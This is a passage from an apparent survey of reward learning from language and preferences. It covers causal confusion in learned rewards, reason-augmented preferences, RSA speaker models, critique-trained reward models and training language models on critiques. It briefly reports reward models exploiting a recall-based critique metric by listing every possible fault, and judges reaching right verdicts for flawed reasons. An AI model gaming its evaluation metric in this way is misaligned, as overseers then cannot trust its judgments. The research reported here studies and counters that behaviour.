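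Text2Reward also assumes access to the task's source code and to a stock of example instructions with matching reward code, as *DrS* (2024) points out, and neither is available for a private house.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

A reward function learned from recorded behaviour can rely on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters, an error known as *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* when it happens during reward learning. The reward itself is then wrong, unlike in CoinRun, so an agent that is better at maximising it may behave worse.

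Tien and colleagues' feeding and itch-scratching robots had this problem, and so did a simpler robot arm that had to reach a target. The arm's learned reward scored the better attempt higher in 96.6% of test comparisons, but the arm trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. In the recorded attempts, joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The arm folded itself up and collected this bonus by spinning faster than it had in any recording.

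More accurate predictions did not reliably improve the robot's behaviour. When Tien and colleagues simulated errors in people's choices, a reward function with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Penalising the robot for straying from the recorded situations also made its behaviour worse.

Removing irrelevant measurements did help the reaching arm, and the more of them the researchers removed, the better it did. This is encouraging for language, since a teacher can easily say what doesn't matter. Other results suggest that naming the relevant features would not always be enough:

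- In the feeding task, the measurement that the learned reward misused, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was a relevant one, so removing irrelevant measurements did not help.
- In the scratching task, the learned reward had every measurement it needed but could not combine them into the idea of a scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made signal for "scratched".
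- When the learned reward had no information about the food on the spoon, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

A comment could in principle supply the missing idea in the scratching task. It could not make the food visible.

### Adding reasons to choices

A choice between two clips doesn't show why the person made it, so *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends also asking people for a short explanation. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether these explanations prevent causal confusion.

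The researchers simulated a robot arm at a table with a large cube and a small one. The better clip always showed the arm handling the large cube, and the reason given was always "the cube is larger". In the picking task, the large cube was red in every training clip, so size and colour were perfectly confounded. At test time, they swapped the colours.

Their method, ReCouPLe, uses an embedding φ of each clip and an embedding ψ of the reason. It splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

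φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Both φ∥ and φ⊥ contribute to the reward. During training, the reward from φ∥ alone has to account for the person's choice, and the strict version of the method penalises any difference between the two clips' rewards from φ⊥. For example, if someone prefers a clip because the cube is larger, only the part of the reward related to the cube's size may explain the choice.

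The table gives the percentage of colour-swapped comparisons that each reward function got right in the picking task. One set of experiments used measurements of the cubes and the other used camera images.

| Training data and method | Measurements | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, one task | 54.0 | 16.7 |
| Choices, two tasks | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| Choices and reasons, simple method | 62.0 | 29.0 |
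| Choices and reasons, ReCouPLe (strict) | 82.0 | 70.7 |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 94% on measurements and 83% on images. A score of 16.7% is far worse than guessing, so those reward functions depended mostly on colour. The simple method trained the network to predict which clip fitted the reason better, as well as predicting the choice as usual. It barely helped with measurements and only a little with images. All the two-task methods received a task description that already contained the words "larger cube", but that didn't prevent the confusion either.

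Most of ReCouPLe's gain came from restricting what else could explain the choice. Without that restriction, its average accuracy on colour-swapped comparisons fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% from learning from choices alone. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy in the picking task was still 78%. Varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy in that task from 82% to 87%.

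But the reason needed varied training tasks to break the confound. ReCouPLe's clip network learns from these comparisons, and if large cubes had been red in every task, it could have fitted the data perfectly by placing redness in the direction of "larger". The second training task helped prevent this, because its large cube was blue while the reason stayed the same. All of the experiments on confounded colours included tasks with opposite colours. The learner that saw only choices had the same mixture of tasks and still failed, so the reasons helped the learner use variation that was already in the data.

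When the training data varied more, adding reasons sometimes helped only a little. With four tasks and measurements as input, ReCouPLe averaged 88% on colour-swapped comparisons, against 86% for choices alone. With images as input, the gap remained large, at 98.5% against 70.5%.

Transfer to a new task was weaker. ReCouPLe was trained on pushing an object, pushing it round a wall and carrying it over a wall, then tested on a task where the arm had to pick up and place the object with no wall present. It judged 66% of comparisons correctly. Training on choices alone gave 55%, little better than chance.

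A program generated all of these reasons, and none were false. Real people may misjudge their own motives, mention the least important of several reasons, or say "it just looked better". So although adding language reduced causal confusion in simulation, these experiments don't show that people's reasons would have the same effect.

### Using language to rule features out

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) shows how to resolve a confound without a second task. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. It learns from demonstrations that come with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's situation is described by 19 labelled numbers, including the positions of the mug and the laptop. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks which numbers matter.

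During training, the method changes each of the unmarked numbers at random and penalises the reward function r if its output changes:

penalty = sum of |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)| over all unmarked j.

If the laptop always stood next to the person in the demonstrations, the data could not show which of them the robot should avoid. The random changes add the missing cases by moving the person but not the laptop, so the reward function has to stop depending on the person.

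A version that received the same instructions as an extra input, without the penalty, tended to overfit to coincidences in the demonstrations. It needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, the researchers used each learned reward function to choose a movement for preferences absent from the training data. The shortfall from the best available movement was 45% smaller with GPT-4o's marks than with instructions alone, and 59% smaller with perfect marks.

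When instructions were clear, GPT-4o marked every number that mattered, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", almost half were irrelevant. Another model, GPT-5, then compared the demonstration with the shortest route and guessed what the person wanted the robot to avoid. At least one of its guesses was right in 76% of cases, and the share of irrelevant marks fell to about 30%.

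This is stronger evidence than a test with synthetic demonstrations alone, but the method needs a list of labelled measurements. A camera image has no separate number for the laptop's position that a program could change. The penalty also would not have protected the patient in the feeding task, where the learned reward used the right measurement in the wrong way.

### Reward models that write critiques

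Reward functions for language models, usually called *reward models*, have to judge answers to almost any question, so nobody can list the relevant features in advance. Many reward models now write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that the score for answer A can be the log probability that the model gives "A" as its verdict after writing the critique. Here the critique is meant to improve the reward model's judgment, but developers can also train a language model directly on critiques, without a reward model.

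Developers commonly train these judges by rewarding correct verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge with two options can often be right for bad reasons. They compared models' critiques with those of human annotators in HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers with written feedback. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a small model trained specifically as a judge. This hardly ever happened in mathematics, because it is difficult to reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

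Wang and colleagues therefore gave the judge an additional reward if its critique resembled the human one. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right verdict earns 1, and a right verdict with a matching critique earns up to 1 more. Another language model extracts the main points of both critiques and measures their overlap. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also trains judges on human critiques, uses a similar measure to evaluate them:

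F1 = 2M / (a + h),

where M is the number of matching points (or their total weight, if matches are partial), a the number of points in the model's critique and h the number in the human's. If the human makes three points and the model makes four, two of which match, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. That passes Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. If the model adds another irrelevant complaint, F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus. Counting only how many of the human's points the model found would encourage it to list every fault it could think of, and the researchers did find that judges exploited that measure.

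The comparison with a human critique is important. GPT-5 mini agreed with Wang and colleagues' own labels 49% of the time when they asked it directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it instead measured the critique's overlap with a human one. They had only 49 labelled examples, but the gap is large.

Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for answers that have no critique. It has to keep learning as the judge changes, or its predictions get worse. Giving the bonus only to answers with human critiques worked worse than using no critiques at all.

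With both parts in place, a 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all seven test sets, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, compared with 61.6% for the same judge without the critique bonus. However, the seven scores they list average 63.4%, which makes the gain 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The gain is modest, but it extends beyond the source of the human critiques, since six of the seven test sets came from elsewhere. It also carried over to the behaviour of language models trained with the judges. The researchers trained one model with each judge and had four other models compare the answers. The model trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so the known tendency of model judges to favour longer answers does not explain its wins.

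Unlike the colour-swapped cubes, these test sets were not designed to separate good reasons from the cues that usually accompany them. A judge's verdict also may not depend on its critique, even when the critique matches a human's. The critique could correctly identify a factual error in one answer while the verdict is based on something else.

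## Modelling why the speaker chose those words

An owner who tells the charging robot "Go to the living room" could instead have said "Stay out of the kitchen" or "Keep away from people who are cooking". The owner's choice of words is evidence about what they want. The pragmatic learner that Sumers, Ho and colleagues built in 2020 used such evidence through two hand-written rules of thumb. A speaker model is more general. It gives a probability to each thing a person might say, given what that person wants, and the learner uses these probabilities to infer what the person wants from what they said.

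### The Rational Speech Acts framework

Most speaker models build on the *Rational Speech Acts* framework (RSA), which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It describes a literal listener, a speaker who talks to that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker:

P_literal(w | u) ∝ L(u, w)

P_speaker(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

P_pragmatic(w | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | w) · P(w)

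Here w is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and ∝ means the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. L(u, w) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false, so the literal listener rules out only the states in which the utterance is false. The speaker knows the true state and favours utterances with a high utility U. In the standard version, U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the true state after hearing the utterance. β sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance, and at 0 the choice is random. P(w) is the probability the pragmatic listener gave to w before hearing the utterance.

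*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the remark "I ate some of the cookies", which most people take to mean "some but not all". Suppose Alice ate at least one of three cookies and can say either "some" or "all". "Some" is true whether she ate one, two or three, so the literal listener gives each number a probability of 1/3.

If Alice ate all three, the literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1/3 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all". With β = 1, she therefore says "all" three times out of four. If she ate one or two, only "some" is true, so she always says that. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore weights the three possibilities by 1, 1 and 1/4, and the probability that she ate all three falls from 33% to 11%, or to below 2% with β = 3.

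The inference depends on what else Alice could have said. If she could not have said "all", the pragmatic listener would learn no more from "some" than the literal listener does.

### Advice for one decision or for many

The standard framework assumes that the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth, whereas Sumers and colleagues assume that the speaker wants the listener to act well. In their example, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The mushrooms come in nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's value is the sum of the weights of its colour and texture: +2 for green, −2 for blue, +1 for spotted, −1 for striped, and 0 for red or solid. Every patch has three different kinds. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones.

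The horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will pick from after hearing the advice. The utility of a remark is

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future,

where U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the patch in view, and U_future is the average over all 84 possible patches.

The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red one". A literal tourist takes that kind of mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. The guide can also give a description, such as "Green is +2", in which case a literal tourist favours green mushrooms and assumes nothing about the other features.

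Suppose that the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The formulas give these utilities for three remarks:

| Remark | This patch (H = 1) | Average patch | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

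The instruction is best for a single decision, but only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and it gives the tourist no guidance in the rest. "Green is +2" is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green, but it is the best of the three remarks for a tourist who will visit several more patches.

Sumers and colleagues found the same shift when they simulated a speaker across all 84 starting patches. At H = 1, instructions earned the highest possible average reward, 1.75. At longer horizons, descriptions earned more, and a speaker who could use both eventually used only descriptions. With five mushrooms in each patch instead of three, instructions had a larger advantage at short horizons, because naming one feature was less likely to single out the best mushroom.

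### Inferring the horizon along with the reward

A listener who knows the horizon can apply the last RSA equation directly, asking which reward weights would have made the guide's remark a good choice. But an owner rarely announces how many evenings a remark is meant to cover. Sumers and colleagues therefore let the listener treat the horizon as unknown and add up the possibilities:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P_speaker(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w),

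where w is now the list of reward weights and s the patch in view.

The listener uses the type of remark to infer the guide's horizon. An instruction such as "Take the spotted red one" is more likely to come from a guide who is thinking only about this patch, so the listener concludes mainly that this mushroom is better than its neighbours. A description is more likely to come from a guide who is thinking ahead, so the listener applies it more widely. The listener also learns about features the guide didn't mention. After hearing "Green is +2", it infers that no texture is likely to be worth +2 or −2.

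To test the model, the researchers recruited 119 people online to play the guide. The 99 who passed the checks each advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches, producing 2,772 utterances. Participants chose their advice from menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and they never saw what the tourists did with it. Most participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, as the theory predicts.

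The table shows how well different listeners did with this advice. Future reward is the average over all patches, on a scale where random picking earns 0 and perfect picking earns 1.75. The last column shows each listener's total regret after it went on to learn from its own experience for 25 picks.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
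| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon scored slightly higher on future reward than the one that knew it, presumably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. The listener that knew the horizon did slightly better on regret. The researchers chose β by trying ten values on the same data, which slightly favours the pragmatic listeners, but the one that inferred the horizon scored at least 0.91 for every β from 2 to 10.

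In 57% of instructions, the participant named a kind of mushroom that was not the best overall, often because the best kind wasn't in the patch. The literal listener kept picking the named kind whenever it appeared, even after learning from experience that another was probably better, which caused part of its regret. A pragmatic listener treats an instruction as evidence about the reward, so later evidence can outweigh it.

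### Why descriptions did not benefit

Pragmatic inference raised the future reward from an average instruction by 0.42 but lowered the future reward from an average description by 0.07, so the whole gain came from instructions.

The loss arises because the pragmatic listener assumes that guides exaggerate, whereas participants nearly always chose the true number. A guide who cared only about the tourist's reward would exaggerate. By the formulas above, the false "Spotted is +2" earns 0.64 in an average patch and the true "Spotted is +1" earns 0.56, because a literal tourist who hears the larger number picks spotted mushrooms more consistently. The pragmatic listener therefore doesn't take the stated number literally, and after "Spotted is +1" it still treats +2 as plausible. Sumers and colleagues suggest modelling speakers as aiming for both truth and reward.

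The experiment also leaves out much of what makes real feedback hard to interpret. Speaker and listener agreed on what every word meant, and only 25 utterances were possible. The later patches contained the same nine kinds of mushroom as the first, so the test covered held-out cases but not out-of-distribution ones.

### Choosing a flight and describing a taste

People who type freely often mix the two kinds of language. In "I'd like the JetBlue flight", a traveller picks out a flight and may also be expressing a taste for the airline. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model this with a mixture:

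P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ),

where θ is the list of the traveller's preferences and M the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability of the words if the traveller only wants to get the best flight in the current set. P_reward is their probability if the traveller is describing preferences without regard to the current options. The weight α is the speaker's "nearsightedness".

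Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive one on offer, and the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: the traveller likes JetBlue, or the traveller likes expensive flights. Both make the same flight the best choice, and a traveller could equally well call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", so P_action is 0.5 under either hypothesis. Someone describing a taste for JetBlue would be much more likely to mention the airline than someone describing a taste for expensive flights, so let P_reward be 0.9 under the JetBlue hypothesis and 0.1 under the other.

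With α = 0.5, the probability of the words is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if the traveller likes JetBlue and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 if not. The learner's belief that the traveller likes JetBlue rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the traveller says the same thing about a second set where JetBlue is again the most expensive, this belief rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

A learner that considers only the chosen flight stays at 0.5, however often this happens, because airline and price are confounded in these sets. The speaker's choice of words separates the two. If JetBlue were the *cheapest* option in the second set, the choice of flight would also be informative, and the mixture's belief would rise to 0.97.

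At the other extreme, a learner that treats every remark as a description reaches 0.90 after one utterance and 0.99 after two. This is too confident if the traveller mentioned JetBlue only because it was the easiest way to identify the flight.

### Results on FlightPref

Lin and colleagues collected the FlightPref dataset from pairs of people playing a booking game. One player, the customer, received made-up preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each round, both players saw three new flights. The other player, the assistant, could book the flight the customer seemed likely to want or ask the customer to describe it. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for help lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

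The dataset has 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some customers identified only one flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others tried to list all their preferences.

The researchers trained neural networks to link words with flights and with preferences, then built the speaker model from these networks. They tested each learner on 1,000 random sets of three flights and counted how often its estimated preferences led it to the truly best one. Random guessing would find the best flight 33% of the time.

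| Learner | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action term only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward term only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both terms (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Knows two of the eight preferences exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows three of the eight preferences exactly | 60.2% |

Using both terms gave a 12% relative improvement over using the action term alone, as earlier systems did to learn rewards from instructions. The improvement over the reward term alone was only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from reading the remarks as descriptions.

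Modelling the speaker mattered more than this last comparison suggests. The researchers also tried two learners that inferred preferences directly from words, without calculating how likely a person with given preferences would be to choose those words over others. These learners reached 53.6% and 52.7%.

The relative value of the two terms changed during a game. The reward term helped most at the start, because customers usually mentioned their strongest preferences. Later they tended to repeat themselves, while each new choice of flight still provided some evidence about every feature.

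A fixed α of 0.5 is a compromise between people who talk in different ways. Choosing the better of the two terms for each round in hindsight would have raised accuracy to 62.9%. Unlike the mushroom listener, this learner didn't infer from a remark how far ahead the speaker was thinking. The network that matched words to flights also limited accuracy, because it picked the right flight for the current choice only 74% of the time.

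The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The evaluation used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The test flights were also new combinations of the same eight features, so accuracy on them doesn't show how well the learner would perform on, say, an airline that never appeared in training.

### What the speaker leaves out

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) focus on what a person doesn't mention. A participant compares two mushrooms, picks one and says which features mattered. The learner assumes the features they didn't mention were irrelevant to this choice. It then creates extra training comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's choice the same.

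For example, suppose someone prefers a light, harmless mushroom to a heavy, poisonous one because of the poison. The learner swaps the two weights and adds a comparison in which the harmless mushroom is heavy and still preferred. If k unmentioned features differ between the mushrooms, there are 2^k − 1 possible swaps, so with four features one answer yields 15 extra comparisons. Like the random changes in *Masked IRL*, the swaps can remove a confound, such as one between weight and poison.

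The method also collects answers about which mushroom is better on each feature, and trains the reward function on both kinds of answer with equal weight. In simulations with six features, it needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature affected the reward. It also did better with real language, in a test on 20 sets of preferences and the matching descriptions from FlightPref. A language model, GPT-4, marked which features each description mentioned.

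In a study with 36 people, the method again learned more from the same number of comparisons. The 12 people who gave descriptions along with the other answers didn't find the task significantly harder or slower than the 12 who only made choices, but the 12 who compared the mushrooms on every feature and gave no descriptions did. This is odd, since the people who gave descriptions also made the feature comparisons, and with such small groups it may be due to chance.

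The central assumption is that speakers are indifferent to any feature they don't mention. Lin and colleagues are more cautious, because they think a traveller who asks for an expensive JetBlue flight may still prefer low prices, all else being equal. Suppose a traveller picks a $200 JetBlue flight over a $600 Delta flight and mentions only JetBlue. Swapping the prices produces a comparison in which JetBlue at $600 beats Delta at $200. The learner would then train on a preference that the traveller never expressed and might well disagree with. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, rather than trying every possible value.

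### When the speaker model is wrong

All of these methods can go wrong if people don't talk as the model assumes. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to miss that a person is teaching or to assume they are teaching when they aren't. They studied demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to words.

In their example, a robot watches where a person walks in order to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both the pavement and the grass are allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes no teaching, assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes teaching, assigns probability 1.

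If the person was teaching, the literal robot leans towards the right conclusion but is less confident than it should be. If the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot is certain on weak evidence, and it will be wrong whenever someone happens to take the pavement next to a permitted lawn.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where person and robot share a goal. They rank the four combinations from best to worst:

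1. The pragmatic robot with a teacher does at least as well as the literal robot with a teacher, because the pragmatic robot makes the best possible use of what a teacher does.
2. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher adapts to help the literal robot.
3. With a non-teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because the literal robot makes the best possible use of what a non-teacher does.

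A literal robot with a teacher is therefore never worse off than a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is exact when it applies, so the researchers also tested the ranking with data from 60 people. Half moved around a grid for their own benefit, while the other half knew that someone else would watch them to learn which colours of tile were safe.

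The literal robot inferred the safe colours slightly better even from the people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model perfectly, as the theory predicts. The real teachers were less consistent, and the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the non-teaching model did. Simulating this mixture cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore have differed from the model in other ways that the researchers didn't identify.

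A more accurate model of human behaviour may not solve the problem, since giving the pragmatic robot a model that fitted people's actions much better didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in an example with two possible goals and nine observations. One model matches the frequency of every action exactly and gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125. Another gets some of the frequencies wrong but gives them 0.148, according to the paper's tables. (The paper prints an expression equal to 0.099 for the second model, apparently by mistake.) However, the example relies on another error in the robot's assumptions. The robot starts with even odds on the two goals, although one is twice as common in the data, and the second model's wrong frequencies happen to compensate for this. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would do better.

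In the mushroom experiment, the literal listener learned only about the mushroom that an instruction named. This left a lot of room for improvement, so even listeners that assumed a fixed and often wrong horizon did better, despite this warning. Descriptions already have a useful literal meaning, and with them the pragmatic listener did slightly worse. Pragmatic inference therefore seems worth the risk mainly when the literal meaning is of little use beyond the immediate decision.

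### Language models as speaker models

The speaker models described so far choose from a fixed list, such as 25 menu options or the short utterances in a training set. A language model removes the need for a list because it can assign a probability to any sentence. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to play a person with a particular goal and measures how likely it would be to produce the user's actual words. It repeats this for each candidate goal and applies Bayes' rule. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles, so those words raise the estimated probability that the user wants cocoa.

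Because the list of goals may not include the right one, the researchers also model a person with no stated goal. If this person is more likely to say "I'd like something refreshing" than anyone who wants cocoa or noodles, none of the listed goals explains the remark well, and the language model proposes new ones. This partly solves the problem of a learner that never considers the true hypothesis.

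Related systems ask the language model for something simpler than the probability of a sentence. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), one version has the model pick the most likely set of goals, and another runs a tournament between sets of goals. *Where and What* (2026), on conversational recommendation, compares how likely the user's behaviour would be if they liked an item with how likely it would be if they disliked it. *AutoToM* (2025) has the model judge whether an utterance is "likely" or "unlikely" given the speaker's goal and beliefs. Its prompt states that helpful speakers say what they believe and that speakers who want to hinder others say something different. This builds in the preference for truth that the mushroom guides showed, but the inference then depends on knowing whether the speaker means well.

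*QuickLAP* (2025) learns from a person who physically corrects a machine and comments on its behaviour. It does without a full speaker model, calling the direct modelling of free-form utterances "not feasible". Instead, it uses a language model to mark the features that a comment concerns and suggest how their weights should change, then treats the suggestion as a noisy measurement of the true weights. This is close to the 2020 scoring procedure, with a language model in place of the word lists.

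*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested how well language models reason about speakers and listeners, using a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. For 75, the clue might be "early winter". The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 problems. They compared prompting a model directly, letting it reason step by step, and adding RSA calculations.

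As listeners, the largest models guessed nearly as accurately as people, and RSA did not significantly improve their accuracy. One explanation is that the models already reason this way, since their written reasoning often included other clues the speaker could have given. Another is that they are overconfident. People's guesses for the same clue varied widely, while the models' probabilities clustered on a few numbers, which leaves the RSA calculation little to adjust. If language models are similarly overconfident as speakers, a learner that relies on them will become too sure of what a user wants.

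The models did benefit from RSA as speakers. The table shows how far the listener's guess was from the target, on average, for clues from one model (Qwen3 32B) and from people.

| Source of the clue | Human listeners | Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Model, direct | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Model, direct with RSA | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Model, step by step | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Model, step by step with RSA | 11.6 | 6.8 |
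| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |

The model's best clues were worse than people's when the listeners were human, but appeared to be better when the same model was the listener. This matters for judging systems like Ma and colleagues', which they tested with language models playing the users. A speaker model is likely to fit simulated users better than it fits real people, so a simulated test can hide the mismatch with real people that makes pragmatic inference risky.

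## Training language models directly on critiques

A language model can often improve its answer after reading a critique of it, but it may repeat the mistake when a similar question comes up later without the critique. Training on critiques aims to make the improvement last. Because the model can already read the critique, training can use the resulting change in its output without first turning the critique into a reward function.

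### Attempt, critique, revise

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, taught versions of GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts in five steps:

1. The model writes a summary.
2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
4. The model judges whether each revision incorporates the critique, and the researchers keep the one with the highest probability of a "yes".
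5. They fine-tune a model to produce that revision from the post alone.

The last step leaves the critique out of the input, so the model has to learn to write the improved summary on the first attempt.

With 5,000 training posts, the critique-trained model wrote summaries that beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on the human summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%. These differences are small given the standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. The rate rose to 50.8% when a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries picked the best of 64 summaries from the critique-trained model.

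Much of the improvement in the revisions did not depend on the critiques. Judges preferred the revision to the original summary 63.9% of the time when the model had read the critique, and 59.4% of the time when it had only an instruction to improve the summary. The selected revisions fixed the main fault in only 57.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the critique. A model trained on revisions therefore learns partly from what the critics asked for and partly from changes it would make without a critique.

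The recipe also needs a model that can follow a critique. On the simpler task of removing specified offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%.

### Reinforcing the revised answer

Fine-tuning on selected revisions ignores the bad ones. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use reinforcement learning, which can also learn from failures. Their notation separates what the model sees in training from what it sees later:

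- x₀ is the original prompt, such as a maths problem.
- y₀ is the model's first attempt, and c₀ is the critique of it.
- x₁ is the prompt with the attempt and the critique added.
- y₁ is the revised answer that the model writes after reading x₁.

A user will supply only x₀. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The self-distillation objective is

E[ π(y₁ | x₀) / π_ref(y₁ | x₁) · A(x₀, y₁) ],

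averaged over revisions that the model writes after reading the critiques. Training changes π(y₁ | x₀), the probability of giving the revised answer without having seen the critique.

The fraction is an *importance ratio*. It can correct for the fact that a model gives some answers far more often after reading a critique than it otherwise would. Suppose π_ref is the probability of the revision given the critique. A revision with probability 0.5 with the critique and 0.01 without it then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the reward replaces A, the weighted average is exactly the model's expected reward without critiques.

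This natural choice failed in practice. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences in token probabilities compound. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the logarithm of the ratio averaged 142 per answer, a factor of more than 10⁶¹. With weights this extreme, a handful of answers can dominate an update. Training was still unstable when the researchers limited the ratios with two standard clipping rules. It worked best when they removed the correction by setting π_ref to the model's current probability of the revision given the prompt without the critique, π(y₁ | x₀), and treating it as a constant, so that every revision has a weight of 1. This biases the estimate but makes the updates much steadier.

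A is the *advantage*, the revision's reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the revision more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The usual baseline is the average reward of all the revisions for the same prompt. This baseline fails when the critiques are good. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, two of them correct, and all eight revisions are correct. Each revision earns 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing, although it now has eight correct answers to a problem it usually gets wrong. If each revision has a 95% chance of being correct, all eight are correct about two-thirds of the time.

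Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the *first* attempts. In this example that average is 0.25, so each correct revision has an advantage of 0.75, and the signal fades only as the first attempts improve. They also tried training on correct revisions alone, much as in the 2023 recipe, but this did worse because incorrect revisions then contributed nothing.

### Predicting the critique

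Song and colleagues' other method trains the model to write the critique. The model sees a prompt and an attempt, and training raises the probability of the critique that the critic actually wrote. The loss is

−log π(c | x, y),

with x and y formatted as a request for a critique. The researchers add this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt and the revision. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues had earlier trained game-playing agents to predict explanations.

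It isn't obvious that learning to criticise answers should improve them. Song and colleagues begin their explanation by noting that success can be rare. On one of their puzzles, the untrained model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts. A learner that relies on rewards would need on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate reliably even one component of how it should change, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique. In a simplified setting with fixed data, they prove that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. The proof does not establish that those changes lead to better answers, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

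A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers after training. Self-revision raised accuracy in the two tasks Song and colleagues tested, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

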